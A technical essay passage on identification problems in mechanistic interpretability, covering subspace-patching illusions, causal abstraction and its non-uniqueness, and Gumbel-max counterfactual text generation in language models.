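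Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched vector to the nearest blend of natural class A vectors. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is 0 and the effect disappears. They take this disappearance as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural activation. But the second patch also loses its effect, even though it worked through unit 1, which the network uses for class A. The blend is not a natural activation either, so this check can reject patches that use a normal route.

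### The dispute over subspace patching

The best-known argument about hidden pathways concerns patches that change an activation vector along only one direction. With v as a vector of length 1 in that direction, the patched activation is

new = old + ((source − old) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* how such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. In their toy network, the hidden units are h₁ = X, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = X, and the output is Y = 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals X.

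| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₃ patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. A patch along the direction halfway between them uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂. The output becomes 5, as if the patch had replaced the stored input, although h₃ still holds 1.

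Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect object task, the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for a direction carrying this information with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the intended effect on the output. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average after the patch.

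| Patch | MLP activations in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, minus the part later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the three results roughly agree. In the MLP, patching the whole vector slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it did substantial damage. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect anything by itself eliminated most of the damage. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They expect it in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whether or not the MLP takes part in the task. They also found that, for the same reason, editing a stored fact can succeed in a layer that does not store it.

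Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common, but consider it a fact about distributed representations rather than an illusion. They argue that the test of removing the ignored part also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, h₃ does carry the signal, but the part of its direction that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

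This counterexample does not work as stated. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their case, but after rescaling the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because the toy network has a single output that depends on only one direction, and every candidate reduces to that direction once the part that doesn't affect the output is removed. The example therefore cannot support the test either.

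Their criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction, and they regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. They also show that a patch can halve a lead while barely changing the probability, from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2, though, the average lead was about 3.5 logits, so removing almost half of it is a sizeable effect for one component. In the experiment on facts, the search trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may have learned only to return the other fact's answer.

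Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They find this unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which would be surprising if the direction reflected something the MLP learned. The patch does show how later components would respond to such an activation, but not how the network normally operates.

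Papers seldom address the issue. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the absence of dormant parallel circuits as one of the assumptions behind activation patching. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers, and none had a section stating its identification assumptions.

### Telling a wrong route from a right one

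One safeguard is to measure how far a patched activation is from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Google's Gemma 3 and concluded that its interventions stayed within the natural range. Patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. But most pairs of natural activations scored at least 0.997, so a similarity above 0.99 does not establish that the patched activations were in the natural range. The paper also found that interventions at different tokens shifted activations by about the same amount, although only those at one token had the effect. This is good evidence against general disruption, but a hidden pathway at that token could produce the same result.

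*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, flags any patched activation more than 2 units from the natural average, with distance adjusted for how the activations normally vary. It labels a flagged activation pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference. This label would also apply when a strong effect came through the normal route. By the library's formula, a typical natural activation with 64 dimensions is about 8 units from the average, so the threshold looks far too low for vectors.

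A misleading patch can even be closer to the natural activations than a genuine one. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, natural activations lie on the line (X, 0, X). The genuine patch, (1, 0, 5), is 2.8 from this line, while the misleading one, (3, 2, 1), is 2.4 away.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found the same thing in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful patches depended on them. Liu and Chen then measured how far each successful patch was from natural activations. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures placed patches that used the wrong route farther away than genuine ones only 21% to 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Neither measure exceeded 62% on any task.

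The alternative method reruns the patched network while holding later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This ranked the patches correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the planted pathway pushed single neurons outside their ranges. Some of that success was built in, because holding a planted unit at its natural value of zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in some cases, but no version was reliable.

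Methods that search for an effective patch are especially prone to the problem because they can select any patch that works, whatever pathway it uses. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes relied mainly on those pathways.

One remedy is to change the search objective. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between a patched activation and the average of natural activations with the intended meaning. In a small artificial task, training on this penalty alone cut the gap between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, measured by how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. Accuracy stayed above 99%. Searches that produced smaller gaps also tended to work better on classes left out of training. However, the penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious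 departures, and a short distance does not rule out a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen instead penalized unnatural activations downstream of the patch. In GPT-2, this cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not help when they barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal.

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on later neurons leaving their natural ranges. When they restricted the search in the same way for Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful patches on verb agreement depended on this. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring about one kind of hidden pathway, but the check could easily miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its range.

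## Does knowing every activation identify the concepts a network uses?

Suppose a language model predicts "are" after "The keys next to the counter", but predicts "is" when researchers patch one direction of its activations with the value from a sentence about a single key. The patch shows that setting these activations changes the verb. Researchers usually want to conclude further that the network represents whether the subject is plural along this direction. Plurality is a high-level variable, like the Eiffel Tower's location in the earlier example, so this conclusion depends on the researchers' alignment map, here a rule for which activations count as plural. Someone else might propose a different variable or map that fits equally well.

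### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's inner workings, and offer causal abstraction as a precise way to test claims about high-level variables. It compares two causal models, the network and a simpler algorithm that might describe it. One function, τ, translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in some agreed set,

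τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm. Mathematicians say that intervention and translation commute.

One algorithm for adding three numbers computes S = x + y and then S + z. Another computes T = y + z and then x + T. Two networks both add the numbers correctly, and in each the output is the sum of the hidden units. The first network has three hidden units, which hold x, y and z. The second has two, which hold x + y and z. The table shows the results on the input (1, 2, 3) when S or T takes its value from the input (10, 20, 30).

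| | S taken from the other input | T taken from the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's output | 30 + 3 = 33 | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| Three-unit network | Units (10, 20, 3), output 33 | Units (1, 20, 30), output 51 |
| Two-unit network | Units (30, 3), output 33 | No patch works in general |

Causal abstraction can rule out explanations. For example, it shows that the two-unit network cannot be using T. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations, (3, 3), so the same patch must produce the same output for both. But the rival algorithm predicts 51 for one input and 52 for the other.

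The three-unit network passes both tests on every pair of inputs. It would also pass a test for adding x and z first. We know all its equations, but we can't determine from them which two numbers it adds first, because its output unit adds all three at once.

Researchers call this kind of patch an interchange intervention, and they score an explanation by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Let N(b, s) be the network's output on a base input b after the activations that stand for a variable take their values from a source input s. Let A(b, s) be the algorithm's output after the matching change. Then

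IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, s) = A(b, s)

The two-unit network has an IIA of 100% for S. A language model has too many input pairs to run them all, so its score also has sampling error.

Some high-level variables have no well-defined effect, regardless of the score. In an invented model from Xia and Bareinboim, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each high (1) or low (0). The probability of heart disease is 90% for people with high LDL and low HDL, and 10% for everyone else. Total cholesterol, HDL + LDL, equals 1 when only LDL is high, with a 90% risk, or when only HDL is high, with a 10% risk, so setting the total to 1 has no single effect. The difference, LDL − HDL, avoids this problem because it merges only the cases where both are high or both are low, and these carry the same risk. In general, a map may merge two low-level states only if they have the same high-level consequences.

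### The hierarchy theorem for high-level variables

Xia and Bareinboim also prove an abstract version of the causal hierarchy theorem. A high-level model that agrees with the low-level one on every level 1 quantity will almost never agree with it on levels 2 and 3, and agreement up to level 2 almost never extends to level 3.

In one example, patients take a cancer drug in two doses. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and the drug helps only wealthy patients. A researcher drops wealth from the data and merges the doses into one variable, "completed the treatment". A high-level model fitted to these data can match them perfectly, including the 85% recovery rate among patients who took both doses. It then predicts that 85% would recover if everyone took both, but the true figure is 50%.

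The same thing could happen to someone who labelled thousands of ordinary runs of a language model with high-level variables and fitted a simple causal model to the labels. A researcher who has the weights and a map that merges only equivalent states can instead build the high-level model directly. Xia and Bareinboim's procedure does this by wrapping the low-level functions in the map, and the result agrees with the original model at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

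However, many maps may meet this condition. Each gives a different high-level model, which can be correct at all three levels about its own variables.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly. They searched it using the two approaches that interpretability researchers usually take.

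One study found 85 circuits in a network, each a part that still computed XOR by itself after the rest was deleted. It then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's activations. The average circuit had about 536 such interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

Researchers started with algorithms for computing XOR and searched a network for neurons that implemented them with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

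Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

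It is not surprising that so many readings of the neurons as gates survived, because the test used only activations from ordinary runs. Patching was much more selective. Méloux and colleagues used it on another XOR network to test all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and only four passed.

Those four are also more alike than they look, since all of them compute XOR as "at least one, but not both". Two describe the same calculation with the labels 0 and 1 swapped on the intermediate neurons, so one has a gate for "both" where the other has "not both". The remaining two repeat a check that doesn't affect the answer. In this network, the tests mostly left open which neuron does what, since either of two neurons could serve as the "at least one" gate. Much of the non-uniqueness in the headline numbers may be of this milder kind, but 910,000 explanations are too many for anyone to inspect.

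### Maps that can find any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues tied each variable to particular neurons, and the problem gets much worse with more flexible maps. Suppose the inputs to the three-unit network are whole numbers, and someone proposes that the network first checks whether x is odd. The proposed algorithm sets E to 1 if x is odd and 0 if it is even, sets K to (x − E)/2, and returns 2K + E + y + z. The alignment map splits the unit that holds x into E and K.

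For the input (4, 1, 1), the output is 6. If we take E from an input where x is 7, E becomes 1, the unit changes from 4 to 5, and the output rises to 7, as the algorithm predicts. The IIA is 100% over all pairs of inputs, even though nothing in the network treats odd and even numbers differently.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm is an abstraction of every network, for patches whose values come from other runs, under five assumptions:

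1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If different inputs always produce different activations, the map can recover the input from them and so compute any variable in the algorithm, even if the network doesn't compute it. Swapping that variable between two runs usually gives a combination of values that no input produces. The map can then translate that combination into whatever activations lead to the output the algorithm predicts. A perfect score would therefore mostly reflect the map's flexibility and be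 very little evidence about the network.

The two-unit network is an exception because it violates the second assumption by giving (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) the same activations. Transformers are less likely to violate it. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations.

They also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm for the indirect object task checks whether two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the right one. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, with random weights. A network with random weights has no procedure for picking the right name, so the algorithm must have come from the map. These models do not meet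 the fifth assumption, so the problem occurs in practice even where the theorem does not apply.

Testing a map on new kinds of input can expose some false explanations, because the theorem establishes only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, the IIA was low. But the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have been enough.

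### Are simple maps safe?

The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps, and most researchers already allow only linear ones, in which each high-level variable corresponds to a direction or a set of directions. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a linear map followed the model's ability to do the task fairly closely during training. The most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout, even long before the model could do the task at all.

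Restricting the maps to linear ones relies on the assumption that networks store concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although there were examples in smaller systems, such as recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. Researchers who allow only linear maps would miss variables like these, but if they allow every map, they can find anything. Sutter and colleagues, whose title refers to this dilemma, see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. They note that an earlier debate about the complexity of probes ended without settling the same question.

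*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Its example is a hypothetical model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights. A simplified version has two units, G and P. G is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and it has no effect on anything. P is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model predicts "are" when P is above zero.

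We now define two new variables, V = G and W = P − G. This linear map is invertible, since G = V and P = V + W. On "The man next to the counter", G and P are both −1, so V is −1 and W is 0. If we replace V with its value from "The woman next to the counter", V becomes 1 and W stays at 0, so G = 1 and P = 1, and the model predicts "are". Patching V in the other direction gives P = −3, and the model predicts "is". It looks as though the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

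The checks on unnatural activations from the previous section would not catch the patch that produced "are", because "The women next to the counter" also produces G = 1 and P = 1. The patch also works through P, which the model uses all the time. *Parasite Features* contrasts this with the illusion in Makelov and colleagues' work, where the patch activated a normally inactive direction.

This false explanation is easy to expose in other ways. Without any patch, the model predicts "is" after "The woman", which contradicts a gender rule. We could also patch G alone and see that the verb does not change. The error would be harder to notice if the false variable usually agreed with the real one. *Parasite Features* found such spurious variables in pretrained models on two tasks, verb agreement and two-digit addition, by training linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

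### More varied data

Joshi and colleagues recommend drawing on causal representation learning. This field assumes that human-readable variables, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, produced a set of observations through an unknown function. It looks for conditions under which a method can recover those variables because only one set fits the observations, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

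Passive data are often not enough to identify the concepts. If two concepts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, rotating them by any angle gives two new variables with exactly the same joint distribution, so no number of examples can show which axes are the real ones. But if we also have pairs of texts that differ only in sentiment, the difference between the activations in each pair lies along the sentiment axis, which rules out the other rotations.

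The sparse shift autoencoder, a method Joshi and colleagues describe, trains on pairs of examples that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to reordering and rescaling. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. More pairs of the same kind would not help, because none would show one concept changing without the other. Positivity fails for the same reason when doctors treat every severe case, since the data then include no untreated severe cases for comparison.

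This approach replaces an arbitrary choice of map with assumptions about the data. Researchers can at least state these assumptions, and can sometimes check them by constructing the pairs themselves. Like probing, the approach does not show that the network uses the concepts it recovers, so researchers have to establish that by patching.

### Claiming only what the evidence separates

A more modest option is to report an equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well, instead of a single explanation. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Likewise, what we can say about a representation depends on which interactions we have tried. For the three-unit network, we can say that the hidden layer keeps all three numbers and that the output is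 their total, but not that the network computes x + y first.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out one such class exactly. In the explanations they consider, each concept corresponds to a block of several learned variables. Any invertible change within a block, followed by any reordering of variables with the same possible values, leaves every explanation of this kind intact, as long as the match between blocks and concepts is updated to follow the reordering. Every other invertible change breaks at least one such explanation.

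For example, a change of variables that mixes blocks can replace two binary variables (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂). Setting x₁ to 0 is an ordinary intervention in the old variables, but in the new ones it copies the second variable into the first instead of setting it to a fixed value. A method that recovers blocks but not the variables inside them therefore supports claims about patching a whole block, but not claims about single variables within it.

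We can also ask whether the remaining explanations differ in any way that matters. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a list of candidate explanations. They find an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, run it on the real system, and discard the candidates that were wrong. They repeat this until the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention up to a chosen size. If the true explanation was on the list, those predictions are all correct.

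The procedure was tested on networks that read images of three digits, in which ink colour correlated with digit size. After training on 60,000 images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when a single digit was edited, the networks' answers disagreed with labels based on its shape in 26% of cases. Before these edits, networks that relied on shape had been indistinguishable from networks that relied on colour. The procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to.

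The procedure's weakness is its list of candidates. Some networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and the procedure could then falsely certify agreement with no sign of a problem. Running twenty additional random interventions takes little work, but it exposed only 69% of these false certificates.

### Is this the epidemiologists' "identification"?

Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers confuse validation with identification. Validation means scoring an explanation, for example by its IIA or by how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces. Identification, as they use the word, means stating the assumptions under which that score would support the causal claim. They want every paper that makes a causal claim to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if they failed.

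Lin and Liu judged that five of the ten papers mentioned earlier used a validation score as causal support without stating identification assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept validation separate from causal support. In a second audit of 30 papers, 19 or 26 substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders. None of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions.

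The second audit is weak evidence. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, as they had in the first audit, and say that neither sample can show how common the problem is. The coders also disagreed a good deal: Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.43 on substitution and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Worse, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They could hardly have found a dedicated section in the body of a paper, so the figure of 0 out of 30 adds little evidence. For the audit of ten papers, the main text was searched, but by only one coder. That audit is still enough to show that some of the field's best-known papers did not state their assumptions in one place.

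The word "identification" also has a different meaning here than in epidemiology. In the hospital example, the assumption of no unmeasured confounding fixed the value of an effect at 7.5 percentage points. The assumptions that Lin and Liu list for activation patching serve a different purpose. One is that the patched components account for every causal pathway. The average effect of patching ten heads on a given set of prompts has a single value whether or not other pathways exist, so this assumption matters only for the further claim that those ten heads are the whole mechanism. Another is that the chosen metric reflects the behaviour of interest, which an epidemiologist would treat as a question of measurement.

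Méloux and colleagues borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data could determine its parameters uniquely, and apply it to explanations. Joshi and colleagues allow identification up to an equivalence class. All of these uses concern whether the evidence and assumptions leave more than one answer, but they differ in what the answer is about.

In the hospital, the drug has one true effect, so if two analysts give different figures, at least one is wrong. Explanations of a network only sometimes have a hidden fact of this kind behind them. In the gender example, the hidden fact is that G has no outgoing weights, and patching G alone reveals it. In the three-unit network, no fact about the network settles which numbers it adds first. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe different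 underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Before looking for better evidence, it therefore makes sense to ask whether any intervention could separate the rival explanations.

### Does a useful handle need a unique explanation?

Some researchers reply that none of this matters much, because an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a model, and several explanations can do that at once. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously and note that Wu and colleagues relied on it when they argued, in reply to Makelov and colleagues, that a direction which reliably changes the output is useful whatever else is true of it. Joshi and colleagues cite practical successes in which concepts from a chess-playing network helped grandmasters improve and steering vectors made language models refuse requests.

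Joshi and colleagues answer that success on tested cases does not show where that success will continue. A direction may control refusals on a benchmark but fail on a new kind of prompt, and without a claim about why it worked, nobody can say in advance which prompts it might fail on. Lin and Liu make the narrower point that their requirements do not apply to a paper that only reports a useful tool and avoids causal language.

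The gender example shows why an explanation that is useful for one purpose may not be useful for another. Setting V can change the verb in sentences like those two. But V equals G in an ordinary run, so if an engineer used V to monitor the model and predict the next verb, the monitor would predict "are" after every woman and "is" after every group of men. A false explanation of a safety-relevant behaviour could fail in the same way, letting people control the behaviour without giving them a reliable warning of when it will occur.

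Still, the pragmatists are right that most purposes don't require a unique explanation. The remaining explanations only need to make the same predictions for the intended use. For the three-unit network, they predict the same result for every patch to the hidden units, so an engineer can pick whichever is most convenient. For V, the true and false explanations make the same predictions about some patches between sentences but different predictions about ordinary runs, so an engineer who wants a monitor has to find out which is right.

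## What changes when outputs are sampled, weights are hidden or training is the cause?

A language model's forward pass ends with a probability for every possible next token. A separate sampler then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the result. At temperatures above zero, the sampler picks at random. The network is still deterministic, so a patch has an exact effect on the probabilities. Scores based on them, such as the difference between two logits, do not depend on the sampler.

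The text the model writes does depend on the random pick. Suppose the model wrote "Paris" in the original run, and a patch lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.8 to 0.5. We can't work out from the weights whether the model would still have written "Paris" in that run with the patch in place, because that also depends on how the random pick would have turned out.

### Two noise models that fit the same data

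Beckers gives an example in which the prompt X and the output Y can each be 0 or 1. Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.3 when X is 1 and 0.5 when X is 0. In a structural causal model, all randomness comes from exogenous variables, so we have to add one for the sampler's noise. Each value of the noise determines the output on both prompts, which gives four types of run.

| Type of run | Y if X = 1 | Y if X = 0 | Share in noise model 1 | Share in noise model 2 |
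|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 1 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| Y reverses X | 0 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Y is always 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Y is always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 30% |

Both noise models give the right probabilities for both prompts. Suppose that X and Y were both 1. Under model 1, Y must have been copying X in that run, so Y would have been 0 if X had been 0. Under model 2, Y must have been fixed at 1 in that run, so it would still have been 1. The probability that Y would have been 0 is therefore 1 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, and no number of runs could show which is right. Level 3 collapsed to level 2 in the deterministic case because the prompt was the only exogenous variable, but here the noise is a second one, and nobody has recorded it.

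Beckers's simple semantics avoids the choice because it has no hidden noise. Its answer is 0.5, the ordinary probability of outputting 0 on the prompt X = 0, whatever the original output was.

### Generating counterfactual text with the same noise

Ravfogel and colleagues wanted the original output to count, as did Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. The two groups independently settled on the same noise model, called Gumbel-max:

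1. The network computes a logit for every token.
2. The sampler draws a separate random number for every token from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)).
3. It adds each random number to that token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This selects every token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.
4. To generate the counterfactual, the researcher changes the prompt, the text so far or the network, recomputes the logits, and adds the same random numbers as before.

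Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. We can use the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51 and −0.92, as the logits. If the random numbers added to them are 0.2 and 0.5, the totals are −0.31 and −0.42, and the sampler picks A because its total is higher. With the same random numbers, the sampler would still have picked A if a change to the prompt had raised A's probability to 0.7, since the totals would have been −0.16 and −0.70. If the change had lowered A's probability to 0.5, the totals would have been −0.49 and −0.19, and the sampler would have picked B.

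Any random numbers that made A win at 0.6 would also have made it win at 0.7. Under this property, called counterfactual stability, a different token can replace the original only if the change multiplies the new token's probability by a larger factor than the original's. With two possible outputs, stability amounts to monotonicity, which epidemiologists often assume. In Beckers's example, changing X from 1 to 0 raises the probability that the output is 1, so an output that was already 1 would have stayed 1, as in noise model 2.

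The two groups obtain the noise differently. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator before each token, which takes far less memory than saving a random number for every token in the vocabulary. Saving only the seed, the number that starts the generator, is not enough if the researcher changes a word mid-response and continues from there. The generator would restart, and each later token would get the noise originally used for an earlier one.

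Ravfogel and colleagues work with text generated without saving the noise, so they have to infer it, which is the difficult form of Pearl's abduction step. For each position, they first draw a total (logit plus noise) for the token that appeared, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits. They then draw a total for every other token, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and truncated at the first total. Subtracting each token's logit from its total gives its noise. Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so each draw gives only one possible counterfactual.

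### What the experiments found

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and loses everyone she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new sampling noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it matched for more than a sentence before diverging, and it ended happily. If the noise had been new, nobody could have told whether the name or the noise had changed the ending.

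They also replaced one token in each of the model's responses to 2,000 questions and regenerated the text after it, doing this twice per response. Reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original in both models they tested and at every sampler setting.

In another experiment, the Llama model generated fictional census records, and the researchers switched each person's sex while keeping the noise the same. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose, although the two groups had the same median income before the switch. As in the XOR network, comparing the groups would have missed the effects on individuals. But unlike those in the XOR network, these effects depend on the choice of noise model. The exact quantity here is the change in the probability of each income, given the text before it.

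Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to look for side effects of editing a model. They used the MEMIT method to edit GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. Then they took 500 sentences that the original model had written on other topics and worked out how each would have read if the edited model had written it. The typical edit distance, on a scale from 0 (identical text) to 1, was between 0.10 and 0.15, the smallest side effect of any method they tried. The original model would have reproduced every sentence exactly from the same noise, so the edit must have caused all the differences.

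The edit was less precise in sentences about the Louvre itself. Of the counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed, such as the museum's founder, who in one sentence changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

### Should the counterfactual resemble the original?

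A standard alternative to Gumbel-max puts the tokens in a fixed order and draws one random number between 0 and 1. It then adds up their probabilities in that order and picks the token at which the total passes the random number. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampler picks B. With a different prompt, their probabilities would have been 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table shows the probability that each token would have appeared with the different prompt, given that the sampler picked B with the original one.

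| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| List in the order A, B, C | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| List in the order B, A, C | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| Beckers, with stability added | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Beckers, without stability | 20% | 30% | 50% |

In the first row, the sampler picked B because the random number was between 0.5 and 0.8. With the different prompt, any number in that range gives C. Reordering the list reverses the answer, although the order doesn't affect how often the model writes each token.

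Ravfogel and colleagues reject list-based sampling for this reason. They also prove that if each of three or more tokens has a fixed score plus independent noise from one shared distribution, only Gumbel noise gives the model's probabilities. This condition comes from Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of how people choose between options, and they describe their use of it as an appeal to precedent. Assuming the condition identifies the counterfactual, but no output could confirm or refute that assumption. The same is true of cross-world independence, which is assumed in order to identify a natural indirect effect.

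Beckers objects that both groups replace the model's sampler with one that produces the counterfactuals they want, yet treat the result as the same model. He regards stability as a preference that suits some purposes and not others. If a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probabilities, and a new prompt leaves those probabilities equal, stability requires that the model would have picked the same number. Stability is also unhelpful for finding a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different answer, which many explanations of AI decisions rely on.

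Researchers who want stability can add it without choosing a noise model. Beckers starts from the probabilities under the new prompt, removes the tokens that stability rules out (here only A), and rescales the rest. This gives the fourth row of the table. That row differs from the Gumbel-max row because of the shape of the noise, not stability.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) finds that Gumbel-max counterfactuals always favour the token that actually appeared. In the example here, they raise B's probability from 30% to 77%. Favouring that token can be misleading when its meaning depends on the prompt. If B labels an answer and the new prompt lists the answers in a different order, the method favours the same letter rather than the same answer.

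If someone has recorded the sampler's code and its random state before each token, the noise is known again. Every counterfactual about that program then has one answer, which can be computed in a single run. But the answer may depend on details nobody cares about, such as the order of the token list. Beckers imagines a sampler that takes its seed from the clock. The model's output on a different prompt could then depend on whether we also suppose that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday.

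For most patching studies, the simplest solution is to report the change in probabilities and make no claim about which individual outputs would have changed. Reusing noise still helps when comparing averages, because it removes some of the random variation between two sets of outputs. The average difference is the same under every noise model that gives the right probabilities, so the comparison doesn't require knowing which noise model is correct.

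### Can other people's requests change the output?

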